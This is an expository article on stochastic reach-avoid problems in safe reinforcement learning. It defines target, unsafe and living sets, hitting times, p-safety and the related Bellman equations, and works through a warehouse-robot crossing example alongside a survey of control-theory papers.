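# Stochastic reach-avoid problems in safe reinforcement learning: target sets, unsafe sets and what happens after failure

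## Background: decision processes, hitting times and the example used throughout

A delivery robot has to cross a warehouse floor and reach its dock without hitting anything. Its wheels slip and people walk through the aisles, so no way of driving guarantees that it arrives without a collision. A collision might end the trip, leave the robot stuck while penalties accumulate, or only delay it before it continues to the dock. The mathematical model has to specify which of these happens, because that determines which later rewards and penalties count, and therefore which way of driving is best.

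In control theory, a stochastic reach-avoid problem is one where a controller tries to steer a random process into a target set of states G before it enters an unsafe set U. The remaining states, where the task is still undecided, form the living set L. Examples in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) include aircraft that have to reach their destinations in uncertain weather without colliding with each other or the ground, and an investor who wants to reach a certain level of wealth without first falling below a floor. In reinforcement learning, where the controller improves its behaviour from experience instead of computing it from a known model, a reach-avoid problem is one way to define "safe" precisely.

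### Decision processes and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, … the process is in a state $X_t$, the controller takes an action $A_t$, and chance determines the next state with probability

$$P(y \mid x, a) = \Pr(X_{t+1} = y \mid X_t = x,\ A_t = a).$$

The process is called "Markov" because the right-hand side depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. The modeller must therefore include in the state anything from the past that still affects what comes next. If a dented bumper changes the way the robot steers, for example, the dent has to be part of the state. Each state-action pair also has a numerical reward $r(x, a)$, which the controller aims to accumulate. Many control papers instead use costs, which the controller aims to keep small.

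A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, distinguish policies by how much information the rule may use:

- history-dependent: $\pi_t(a \mid x_0, a_0, \dots, x_t)$, where the whole past may matter;
- time-dependent, which the literature usually calls Markov: $\pi_t(a \mid x)$, where only the current state and the clock matter;
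- stationary: $\pi(a \mid x)$, where only the current state matters.

A robot that always slows down at one corner follows a stationary policy. If it slows down everywhere after ten minutes, its policy is time-dependent. If it slows down after its third near miss, its policy is history-dependent, unless the state includes a count of near misses.

Stationary policies are by far the easiest to store and learn. Chatterjee and colleagues prove, under mild technical conditions, that some deterministic stationary policy maximises the probability of reaching the target set before the unsafe set, provided that every allowed policy eventually brings the process into one of the two sets. With a limit on the probability of failure, stationary policies may no longer be enough. Omidi and colleagues construct cases where, among policies that respect the limit, the best time-dependent policy has a higher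 success probability than every stationary policy, by a margin as close to one as desired.

To compare policies one needs a score. The value function gives the expected total reward from a starting state x when the controller follows π:

$$V^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(X_t, A_t)\ \Big|\ X_0 = x\Big].$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full, but the sum may be infinite. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. This interpretation matters more for safety, because it means a discounted controller behaves as if the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

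Value functions satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\Big[r(x, a) + \gamma \sum_y P(y \mid x, a)\, V^\pi(y)\Big].$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward earned now plus the discounted average value of wherever the process goes next. For the best achievable value, a maximum over actions replaces the average over $\pi(a \mid x)$. Most reinforcement learning algorithms repeatedly adjust estimates of V until the two sides of the equation match.

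An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, $X_0, A_0, X_1, \dots, X_T$, where the final step $T$ is usually random. The next episode starts afresh, whatever happened in the last one. Much work on safe learning relies on this. For instance, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) makes the unsafe states terminal, so that entering one ends the run. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a robot that heads for a recharge station while avoiding dangerous terrain, and treats failure, such as running out of energy, as an error state that the robot cannot leave. By contrast, *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concerns systems that nobody can restart, or that restart so rarely that the learner cannot count on it, so whatever follows a collision is part of the same run.

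### Hitting times and constraints

The hitting time of a set B is the first time step at which the process is in B:

$$\tau_B = \min\{t \ge 0 : X_t \in B\}, \qquad \tau_B = \infty \text{ if the process never enters } B.$$

A hitting time is random, since two runs under the same policy can reach the dock at different times or not at all. The robot reaches the target before the unsafe set when $\tau_G < \tau_U$, where $\tau_G$ and $\tau_U$ are the hitting times of the two sets. If the robot parks in a corner forever, both hitting times are infinite and the inequality is false, so the run has neither succeeded nor failed.

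Solving the reaching and avoiding problems separately and then combining the answers can give the wrong result, as Hsu and colleagues explain in a setting without randomness. From some states, a controller can reach the target and can also stay out of the unsafe set for ever, but no single course of action does both. Such a state passes both separate analyses even though the joint task is impossible from there. Other states fail the avoidance test because the controller cannot stay safe for ever, yet it can still complete the joint task by reaching the target before it fails.

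Often the designer wants something besides arrival, such as a short trip, and wants to cap the risk taken for it. The standard form for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second quantity $c(x, a)$ and a limit d on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t r(X_t, A_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t c(X_t, A_t)\Big] \le d.$$

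In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, for example, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021) minimise the expected cost of a trip while keeping the probability of entering the unsafe set before the target at or below a number p. Omidi and colleagues instead maximise the probability of success, again with a cap on the probability of failure.

A cap on the probability of failure fits the general form only if the costs along a run add up to exactly 1 when the run fails and 0 when it does not, because a probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. Setting c to 1 in every unsafe state does not guarantee this, since a run in which the robot spends five counted steps in an unsafe state contributes 5 instead of 1.

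### The running example

The example has three states: a living state s, a target state g and an unsafe state u. State s can represent the robot at a crossing just outside its dock. "Direct" means driving straight over. "Careful" means edging forward and giving way when someone comes, which leaves the robot at the crossing, where it has to choose again.

| Current state | Action | Next state g | Next state u | Next state s |
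|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | direct | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| s | careful | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| s | wait (only where the text says so) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u | none to choose (only where the process may continue after failure) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The run ends when the robot reaches g and completes the delivery. The last row covers the version in which the run continues after a collision. At each step, staff free the robot and bring it to the dock with probability 1/2; otherwise it stays where it is.

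The "wait" action represents a real behaviour. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot can typically stay safe by remaining at rest indefinitely, but a robot that does this never delivers the parcel. Any rule that only requires avoiding U therefore allows the robot to wait forever. Omidi and colleagues also use a single living state with a stay-put action in their main counterexample to stationary policies, so this small example is enough to show the difficulties that matter here.

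When only "direct" and "careful" are available, a stationary policy is a single number q, the probability of choosing "direct" whenever the robot is at s. A time-dependent policy is a sequence $q_0, q_1, q_2, \dots$, with one number for each time step. Letting the policy also depend on history adds nothing at s, because "direct" always moves the robot away and u never leads back. A robot still at s after t steps must therefore have chosen "careful" t times, so t determines its history. Once "wait" is available, this is no longer true, because different mixtures of waiting and edging forward can take the same number of steps.

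For the policy that always chooses "careful", the Bellman equation at s reads

$$V(s) = r(s, \text{careful}) + \gamma\,\big[0.45\,V(s) + 0.5\,V(g) + 0.05\,V(u)\big].$$

V(u) depends entirely on what can happen after a collision in the model, not on the crossing itself. Through this equation, V(u) affects how attractive each action at s appears.

### Why a sum of rewards does not record the order

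If the process may continue after failure, hitting times can't be replaced by an undiscounted reward of 1 for being at g and 0 everywhere else. The runs s, g and s, u, g both earn a total of 1, but only the first is a success, because in the second the robot hits somebody on the way. The totals are equal because the sum counts arrival at g at any time and by any route.

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty k for each step spent at u. The total reward is then 1 − k for the run s, u, g and 1 − 2k for the run s, u, u, g. Both runs are failures, but no single k makes both totals 0, since the first is 0 only when k = 1 and the second only when k = 1/2. A penalty can still be right on average. In the example, a robot that collides spends two steps at u on average, so with k = 1/2 the failed runs average 0 and the expected sum equals the success probability. But the designer has to know beforehand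 how long the robot stays at u, and one k may not suit several unsafe states where the robot stays for different lengths of time. A larger k discourages collisions more strongly, but it also changes the task, because failed runs then average below 0, which is worse than a run that never finishes, whereas the success probability counts both as 0.

(Paying the reward only for the move from s to g would work in this example, but only because u never leads back to s. If a robot that has bumped into someone could resume driving from the crossing, its later arrival would earn full marks.)

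What the sum lacks is a memory of whether failure has already happened. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, build that memory into the objective. For a task with a deadline of N steps, the probability of reaching the target first is

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N} \Big(\prod_{j=0}^{t-1} \mathbf{1}_L(X_j)\Big)\, \mathbf{1}_G(X_t)\Big],$$

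where $\mathbf{1}_B(x)$ is 1 if x lies in B and 0 otherwise, and the empty product at t = 0 counts as 1. The product works like a fuse. It stays at 1 while every earlier state was a living one, and a single step outside L sets it to 0 for good. Kariotoglou and colleagues call this objective "sum-multiplicative", and they warn that some approximation methods for ordinary discounted sums do not carry over to it.

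The state can also record whether the process has failed. Omidi and colleagues describe earlier work by Ávila and Junca that does this by adding a yes-or-no variable to each state, which records whether the process has visited the unsafe set. They note that this variable is needed only if the controller may continue after a failure. The reward can then depend on the variable, so a plain sum is adequate again, though there may be up to twice as many states. Instead of using a sum, Hsu and colleagues score a run by its worst safety violation up to the moment it reaches the target set, so later success cannot improve the score of a run that has already failed.

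The last remedy leaves both the states and the reward alone and changes where the sum stops. Chatterjee and colleagues show that, from a living state,

$$\Pr(\tau_G < \tau_U) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\min(\tau_G,\, \tau_U)} \mathbf{1}_G(X_t)\Big],$$

when the process is sure to enter one of the two sets. This is the naive reward from before, 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, with a different upper limit. In the run s, u, g the sum now stops at u with a total of 0, and the arrival one step later earns nothing.

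## How the state space is divided into target, unsafe and living states

Stopping the sum at the first entry into G or U only works if that entry clearly belongs to one side. The designer therefore draws two sets with no state in common, and the living set is whatever remains of the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all states:

$$G \cap U = \varnothing, \qquad L = \mathcal{X} \setminus (G \cup U).$$

The control problem concerns only runs that start in the living set L, because a run that starts in the target set G has already succeeded and one that starts in the unsafe set U has already failed.

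G and U must not overlap, because a run could then enter both at the same step. Suppose part of the dock is closed for repairs and the robot drives from the aisle straight onto the closed part. Neither $\tau_G < \tau_U$ nor $\tau_U < \tau_G$ holds. If a definition permits overlap, the outcome depends on whether the process must also be safe at the moment of arrival. Hsu and colleagues require the process to be outside the unsafe set up to and including that moment, so this run fails. Haesaert, Babuska and Abate (2014), in *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem*, require it only for the steps before arrival, so the same run succeeds.

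### Where the formulation comes from

Researchers studied the avoidance part of the problem first. In 2008, Abate, Prandini and colleagues published *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, which studies systems whose state combines a discrete mode with continuous quantities. In their example, a controller heats several rooms but can run only one heater at a time. The mode is the room being heated, and the continuous quantities are the temperatures of all the rooms, which are subject to random disturbances. The controller tries to keep every temperature within a given range for N steps, so the problem has a region to stay in but no target to reach. They treat this as an optimal control problem, as Amin, Abate and colleagues had done in an earlier conference paper, *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*.

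Chatterjee and colleagues' 2009 work had both a target set and an unsafe set, with no deadline. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) set out two versions of the reach-avoid problem for hybrid systems with a deadline. In the first, the process has to hit the target at some time before the deadline, and in the second, it has to be in the target at the deadline. The paper's examples come from fisheries management and finance. Later work let the target and unsafe sets change over time or be random. *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games* (Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues, 2011) added an opponent who acts after seeing the controller's move.

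In *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros (2012) study continuous-time processes that noise moves at every instant. They ask from which starting states some policy reaches the target before the unsafe set, by time T, with probability above p. Most earlier work on reachability in random systems required success with probability one, which they consider too strict for applications where the designer only needs to control how likely the undesired event is.

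The p-safety papers apply the threshold to the probability of failure instead of success. *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* (Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris, 2021) defines p-safety for processes without actions. In its example, the process can stay in state 1, move to state 2 or finish. From state 2 it can stay, finish or enter the unsafe state 3. The failure probability is 2/21 (about 0.095) from state 1 and 1/6 (about 0.167) from state 2. With a limit of p = 0.1, only state 1 is p-safe, although both are living states. Wisniewski and Bujorianu extended p-safety to decision processes, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) extended it to learning.

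### One partition, many names

Each of these fields brought its own vocabulary:

| Source and field | G | U | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, control theory | A | B | everything else, no name |
| Kamgarpour and colleagues, control theory | target set K | everything outside the safe set K′ | K′ without K |
| Haesaert and colleagues, formal verification | target or goal set K | everything outside the safe set A | A without K |
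| Hsu and colleagues, reinforcement learning | target set | failure set | constraint set without the target |
| Mazumdar and colleagues, reinforcement learning | target or goal set E | forbidden or unsafe set U | taboo set H |
| Bujorianu and colleagues, p-safety | everything outside the living space S | forbidden set U, a part of S | S without U |

The same letter can denote different sets, so A is the target in one row and the set of permitted states in another. The word "taboo" is even more confusing. In the older theory of Markov chains, a taboo set is one the process must not enter on its way somewhere, but Mazumdar and colleagues use the term for the set where the process spends its time until the task is decided. The "living space" of Bujorianu and colleagues includes the unsafe states, which L does not. In formal verification, where engineers check that a system meets a written specification,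 the whole task is also called "bounded until", meaning that the process must stay in the permitted states until it reaches the target, within N steps.

The term "safe set" needs the most care because its meaning varies between papers. Haesaert and colleagues use it for all permitted states, which make up L ∪ G when G and U are disjoint. Abate and colleagues also use it this way, but their "probabilistic safe set" contains the starting states from which the probability of leaving the permitted region within N steps is at most some ε. Hsu and colleagues use "safe set" only for the states from which a controller can keep the system out of U forever.

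These meanings of "safe" give different results at the crossing in the running example. State s is outside U, so it is safe in the sense of being permitted. If the robot always drives straight over, it collides with probability 0.2, so s belongs to the probabilistic safe set for ε = 0.25 but not for ε = 0.1. In Hsu and colleagues' sense, s is safe only if the robot can wait, since both other actions may end in a collision. "Outside U" and "p-safe" are less ambiguous terms for the first two meanings.

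### What counts as success

The same three sets can go with several definitions of success. Suppose, departing from the running example, that the dock has a faulty latch and the robot can roll back out. It waits for its chance at the crossing, docks at step 3, rolls out at step 4 and hits somebody at step 6:

$$s,\ s,\ s,\ g,\ s,\ s,\ u.$$

With a deadline of N = 5, this run gets the following verdicts:

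| Variant | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Target hit by the deadline | $\tau_G < \tau_U$ and $\tau_G \le N$ | success |
| Target occupied at the deadline | $X_N \in G$ and $\tau_U > N$ | failure, since the robot is at s |
| Target hit, no deadline | $\tau_G < \tau_U$ | success |
| Reach and stay | in G from some step onwards, and $\tau_U = \infty$ | failure, since it rolls out and does not return |
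| Pure avoidance until the deadline | $\tau_U > N$ | success |
| Pure avoidance for ever | $\tau_U = \infty$ | failure at step 6 |

Moving the deadline N can change whether a given run succeeds. If the robot has to hit the target by the deadline, a later deadline can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. If the robot has to avoid U until the deadline, a later one can only turn a success into a failure. If the robot has to be in the target at the deadline, a later one can do either. For example, this run succeeds with N = 3 and fails with N = 5.

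Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues distinguish hitting the target from occupying it by when they check the process. To determine whether the process hits the target by time T, they check it at the earliest of $\tau_G$, $\tau_U$ and T. To determine whether it occupies the target at T, they check it at the earlier of $\tau_U$ and T. In both cases, the run succeeds if the process is in G at that time. In the second case, the run continues after the process reaches the target, so the model needs a rule for how the process moves inside G. The running example does not need such a rule because the run ends at g.

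If the target set G is empty, the problem becomes pure avoidance, and the robot that parks in a corner forever now succeeds. If the unsafe set U is empty, the problem becomes plain reachability, and the robot can take any route to the target. Haesaert and colleagues treat both as special cases of reach-avoid, because staying inside a set is the same event as never reaching a state outside it.

A policy may respect its safety limit up to a fixed horizon and still enter an unsafe state later. For example, a robot with a 1 per cent risk of collision at every step has a 0.37 probability of getting through 100 steps unharmed, but a probability of only about 0.00004 of getting through 1,000. Mazumdar and colleagues object to fixed horizons for this reason. They instead end the run when it first enters the target set G or the unsafe set U, so the length of the run is random.

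A system that can reach the target may not be able to stay there. Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, give the example of a vehicle that enters its target area too fast to stop inside it. They first find the largest part of the target in which a controller can keep the vehicle forever, then solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem with that smaller part as G. The rest of the old target becomes living states. They prove that this method finds exactly the states from which a controller can reach the target and stay there while avoiding the unsafe set, despite any disturbance up to a given size. With unbounded noise, such as the Gaussian disturbances in the heating example, the smaller part would typically be empty, because a large enough disturbance eventually pushes the system out. The designer would then have to require only that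 the system stay in the target for a long time with high probability.

### States that are hard to place

A car drives at 20 metres per second towards a wall 15 metres ahead. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The crash is certain, but the car is still in L because U contains only states in which failure has already happened. With a time step of a tenth of a second, the car spends nine more steps in L before it enters U. L therefore contains doomed states, from which the failure probability is 1 under every policy.

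Moving doomed states into U would not change the failure probability from any other state, because a run that enters a doomed state fails anyway. But it would make failure come earlier, which changes any reward or cost that counts until failure. The designer would also have to know the braking distance, and a learning controller often starts without that kind of knowledge. If the driver had even a small chance of swerving clear, the state would not be doomed, and putting it in U would overstate the risk.

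A state from which the agent cannot avoid U for ever is not necessarily doomed, because the agent may be able to reach the target first. Hsu and colleagues use the example of a particle that moves upwards at constant speed inside a rectangle and can steer only left or right. It has to reach a target box without touching three obstacles or leaving the rectangle. If its sideways speed equals its upward speed, the doomed states beneath each obstacle form a triangle half as tall as the obstacle is wide (unless the target lies in between), because from there the particle hits the obstacle before it can get round the edge. From everywhere else, the particle eventually leaves through the top because it can't stop. It therefore can't stay safe for ever from any state, but it can complete its task from many of them.

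U can consist entirely of harmless states. Hsu and colleagues also mention a self-driving car that must not enter an intersection until it has reached a point where other traffic can see it. Here the intersection is U and the visible position is G, so the partition expresses a rule about order.

Targets next to unsafe states cause no difficulty in a model with finitely many states, where the robot can step from s into either g or u. In continuous space, each state on the edge between them must be assigned to one set or the other. The main equivalence result of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues assumes that G and U are disjoint and that each contains its own boundary. Two such sets cannot touch, since they would share the states on the common edge, so at least a thin strip of living states must separate them. A model with discrete time steps can also miss a failure. A robot that moves at one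 metre per second and is observed once per second can cross a half-metre strip of U between two observations. The model then records a living state followed by a target state and counts the run as a success. Shorter steps or a wider U would prevent this.

Making U too small is more dangerous than making it too large. If the map leaves out a glass door, a robot that drives through the door may count as successful, even though the calculation is correct for the U it was given. If U is too large, every run that enters the real unsafe set before the target still counts as a failure, along with some harmless runs, so for any fixed policy the calculated failure probability is at least as high as the true one. However, too large a U can make the task impossible. In an aisle 1.2 metres wide, the centre of a robot 0.6 metres wide has 0.6 metres to move in, and an extra margin of 0.3 metres on each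 side leaves it no room.

A designer who knows how likely each possible boundary is can include that uncertainty in the model. Summers, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic system controller synthesis for reachability specifications encoded by random sets*, treat both the target and the unsafe set as random and maximise the probability of reaching the target while avoiding the unsafe set.

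A partition based only on the robot's position fails when obstacles move, because the same patch of floor can be free at one moment and occupied the next. If the obstacle follows a timetable, adding time to the state is enough. Abate and colleagues allow for this by letting the permitted region vary with time. If the obstacle is a person who walks unpredictably, the state must also include that person's position. On a floor of 1,000 cells, one robot and one person give a million combinations of positions, and a second person raises that to a billion.

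Kamgarpour and colleagues avoid some of this growth by using relative coordinates. Their quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, has to hover over a moving ground vehicle. The state contains only the differences in position and velocity between the two, which takes four numbers for motion in the plane instead of eight. Along each axis, the target set allows differences of up to 0.2 metres in position and 0.2 metres per second in velocity. The permitted region allows up to 1.2 metres and 1 metre per second. Both sets are defined relative to the vehicle, so they stay fixed in these coordinates wherever it drives. If there were a fixed wall to avoid, the state would also have to include the quadrotor's absolute position.

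### The proxy set

Most living states are not one step away from disaster. Mazumdar and colleagues single out those that may be, under the name proxy set: a set of living states such that the process can enter U only from one of them. The smallest proxy set is

$$U' = \Big\{x \in L : \sum_{y \in U} P(y \mid x, a) > 0 \text{ for some action } a\Big\}.$$

Any set of living states that contains the smallest proxy set is also a proxy set. If the designer knows nothing about where the danger lies, the proxy set has to be all of L. In the example from Bujorianu and colleagues, the smallest proxy set contains only state 2, because state 1 never leads directly to the unsafe state. In the warehouse example, it contains only s, which is the only state in L. If the model also included the long aisle leading up to the crossing, and nothing could go wrong in the aisle, the aisle would lie outside the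 smallest proxy set. A learner could then try out actions freely in the aisle and be cautious only at the crossing.

(Mazumdar and colleagues' formal condition is that $\tau_{U'} < \tau_U$ with probability one. Taken literally, a run that goes to the target without entering either set violates it, since both times are then infinite. The condition makes sense for the runs that do enter U.)

The proxy set is defined by looking only one step ahead, so it does not have to include doomed states. The car 15 metres from the wall can no longer avoid the crash, but it moves only about two metres per step, so it is outside the smallest proxy set. Such cases are ruled out if every proxy state has a safe action, which Mazumdar and colleagues define as one with zero probability of leading into U at the next step. A controller that always takes a safe action in proxy states then never enters U, so no living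 state is doomed. The car has no safe action at its last step before the wall, and neither does the robot at the crossing unless it can wait.

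## The probability of success, of failure and of never finishing

A robot that waits at the crossing for ever neither succeeds nor fails, so the probabilities of success and failure need not add up to 1. Because G and U have no state in common, every run does exactly one of three things: it enters G first, it enters U first, or it stays in L for ever. For any policy and any starting state,

$$\Pr(\tau_G < \tau_U) + \Pr(\tau_U < \tau_G) + \Pr(\tau_G = \tau_U = \infty) = 1.$$

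A lower failure probability means a higher success probability only if the probability of never finishing has not increased. Below, $R^\pi(x)$ and $F^\pi(x)$ are the probabilities of success and failure from state x under policy π.

### Looking one step ahead

Take a stationary policy and a living state x. The first step leads to some state y, and because the process is Markov, the rest of the run behaves like a new run from y. Averaging over the first step gives

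$$R^\pi(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \sum_y P(y \mid x, a)\, R^\pi(y) \quad \text{for } x \in L,$$

with $R^\pi = 1$ on G and $R^\pi = 0$ on U. This is the Bellman equation with no rewards and no discounting. The task enters only through the values fixed on G and U.

The failure probability satisfies the same equation with those values swapped, 1 on U and 0 on G. Bujorianu and colleagues recognise this as a Dirichlet problem, like the problem in physics of finding the temperature inside a plate from the temperatures at its edge. With finitely many states, it is a system of linear equations, one for each living state. In their example, state 2 returns to itself with probability 0.4, leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the finish, so $0.6\,F(2) = 0.1$ and $F(2) = 1/6$. State 1 returns to itself with probability 0.3, leads to state 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise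 leads to the finish, so $0.7\,F(1) = 0.4\,F(2)$ and $F(1) = 2/21$.

There is another way to set up the failure equation. Instead of placing a value of 1 in the unsafe states, one can charge the controller for the risk of entering them. The charge for action a in state x is the probability that the next state is unsafe:

$$\kappa(x, a) = \sum_{y \in U} P(y \mid x, a).$$

The failure probability is then the expected total of these charges up to the moment the run enters G or U, and it satisfies

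$$F^\pi(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\Big[\kappa(x, a) + \sum_{y} P(y \mid x, a)\, F^\pi(y)\Big] \quad \text{for } x \in L,$$

with $F^\pi = 0$ on both G and U. The two versions agree because the probability of stepping into U appears once in each, either as the charge or multiplied by the value 1 on the other side.

Adding 1 for entering U and also setting F to 1 on U counts every failure twice. Mazumdar and colleagues add the 1 on entry, and their recursion sums F over all next states, including the unsafe ones, so it is correct only if F is 0 on U. The mistake is easy to make because they describe F as the probability of hitting U before the target, which suggests a value of 1 there. Double counting would make "direct" at the crossing appear to fail with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, and "careful" with probability 0.18 instead of 0.09. A designer with a limit of 0.15 would then wrongly reject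 "careful". The mistake is easier to spot in a doomed state, where the result would be 2, which cannot be a probability.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu use the charge because it puts failure and cost into the same form. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among living states under π. If the process eventually leaves L, the expected number of visits to each living state is an entry of

$$I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1}.$$

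Multiplying this matrix by the average charge in each state gives the failure probability, and multiplying it by the average cost in each state gives the expected cost of the trip. One calculation of expected visits is therefore enough to evaluate the objective and check the safety limit.

### The three probabilities at the crossing

Under "careful", Q is the single number 0.45, so the robot spends an average of 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82 steps at the crossing. At each of these steps, it has a 0.05 chance of colliding and a 0.5 chance of reaching the dock.

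| Policy at s | Success | Failure | Never finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| always direct | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| always careful | 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.909 | 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.091 | 0 |
| always wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Policies that mix "direct" and "careful" lie between the first two rows. If the robot chooses "direct" with probability q whenever it is at s, then

$$F = \frac{0.05 + 0.15\,q}{0.55 + 0.45\,q}.$$

For q = 1/2 this is 0.161, somewhat above the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.091, because a robot that chooses "careful" and stays at the crossing may choose "direct" next time.

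Without the "wait" action, the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1, so the policy with the lowest failure probability also has the highest success probability. Once "wait" is added, the policy that minimises failure never moves the robot, while the policy that maximises success has a 0.091 chance of hitting somebody.

The probabilities of success and failure can jump when a robot goes from rarely moving to never moving. Suppose the robot chooses "careful" with some small probability ε > 0 and otherwise waits. Its failure probability is 0.05ε/(0.55ε). Since ε cancels, the robot eventually fails with probability 0.091 and succeeds with probability 0.909, however small ε is. A smaller ε only makes it take longer, about 1,800 steps on average when ε = 0.001. At ε = 0, the robot waits forever and both probabilities drop to 0. The example of Omidi and colleagues has the same jump,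 which is why stationary policies there cannot accept a slightly lower probability of success in exchange for a slightly lower probability of failure once the designer limits the failure probability.

### An equation with too many solutions

With all three actions available, the best success probability at s satisfies

$$V(s) = \max\{\,0.8,\ \ 0.5 + 0.45\,V(s),\ \ V(s)\,\},$$

where the last entry comes from "wait". The value 10/11 ≈ 0.909 solves this equation. So does 1, and so does every number above 10/11, because "wait" makes any sufficiently large value consistent with itself. For the policy that always waits, the equation reduces to V(s) = V(s), which is true of every number.

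The correct value is the smallest non-negative solution. Let $R_n(x)$ be the highest probability of success within n steps. Any non-negative solution that equals 1 on G is at least as large as $R_0$, which is 1 on G and 0 elsewhere. Applying the right-hand side of the equation turns $R_0$ into $R_1$ and leaves the solution unchanged. Because this operation preserves order, the solution is also at least as large as $R_1$, and repeating the step shows the same for every $R_n$. In a finite model, $R_n$ approaches the true success probability as n grows, so no such solution can lie below it.

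The argument also gives a method of calculation called value iteration, which starts with 1 on G and 0 elsewhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. At the crossing this gives 0.8, 0.86, 0.887, 0.899 and so on, rising towards 0.909. Starting with 1 at s instead gives 1 at every step. Without "wait", the same start gives 0.95, then 0.9275, and falls towards the correct value.

For tasks with a deadline, the intermediate numbers are the best probabilities of success for each number of steps left. Kariotoglou and colleagues calculate them backwards from the deadline. With one step left, the robot should drive straight over, which succeeds with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for edging forward. With two steps left, edging forward and then driving straight over if necessary raises the probability to 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.86. The best policy is therefore to edge forward until the last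 step and then drive straight over, so it depends on the time left even without any limit on failure.

Without a deadline, it is hard to know when to stop iterating. Suppose each attempt at a crossing succeeds with probability 0.0005 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, with no risk of collision. The robot can keep trying, so the true success probability is 1. But if the estimate starts at 0, the first update raises it by only 0.0005, and a program that stops when the change falls below 0.001 reports 0.0005. According to *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, the most widely used verification programs could return arbitrarily wrong results until fairly recently. The paper's method also calculates an upper bound, under extra assumptions, and stops only when the upper and lower bounds are close.

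Even with the correct values, choosing a maximising action at every step does not guarantee a good policy. At V(s) = 10/11, "careful" and "wait" both attain the maximum, but a robot that always breaks the tie in favour of "wait" has a success probability of 0.

### p-safe states

A state x is p-safe under a policy π if $F^\pi(x) \le p$. With p = 0.1, the crossing is p-safe under "careful" but not under "direct". The set of p-safe states therefore depends on the policy as well as the model.

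The set of states that at least one policy makes p-safe depends only on the model and p. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) describes how to find this set by calculating the lowest achievable failure probability for every state and keeping the states where it is at most the limit. (The paper calls the unsafe states the "target set".) At the crossing, the lowest failure probability is 1/11 without "wait" and 0 with it. Adding "wait" therefore puts s in this set however strict the limit is, but doesn't help the robot deliver anything.

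A run that starts in a p-safe state can pass through states that are not p-safe. In the example from Bujorianu and colleagues with p = 0.1, state 1 is p-safe, but a run from it has a 4/7 probability of reaching state 2, which is not. The probability of failure from state 2 is 1/6, so the probability of failure from state 1 is 4/7 × 1/6 = 2/21, or about 0.095. This is below 0.1 because the other runs from state 1 go straight to the finish. To keep the remaining risk below p at every moment, a designer needs every living state the process can reach to be p-safe.

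### Does every run stop?

If every policy eventually brings the process into G or U, the probability of never finishing is 0. Minimising failure is then the same as maximising success, and in a finite model each recursion has only one solution. Papers differ in how much they assume to guarantee that the process finishes.

Mazumdar and colleagues describe the stopping time as "finite almost surely", but they define this as a stronger requirement, that there is a fixed number $\tau_{\max}$ such that every run stops within $\tau_{\max}$ steps, whatever the policy. Under "careful", the probability that the robot is still at the crossing after t steps is $0.45^t$, which is about 0.0003 after ten steps. This probability tends to 0, so the robot stops with probability one, but it is never exactly 0, so no fixed bound exists. Nor does one exist in any other model where the process can return to a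 living state it has already visited. In their proof of the recursion, they infer the fixed bound from the process spending only finitely many steps among the living states. "Careful" is a counterexample to that inference too.

Their test problem does satisfy the assumption. It has three living states and no loops, so every run ends within three steps, and they give the algorithm an upper bound of five. The recursion does not need the bound, but they use it to construct a cautious starting policy for the learner.

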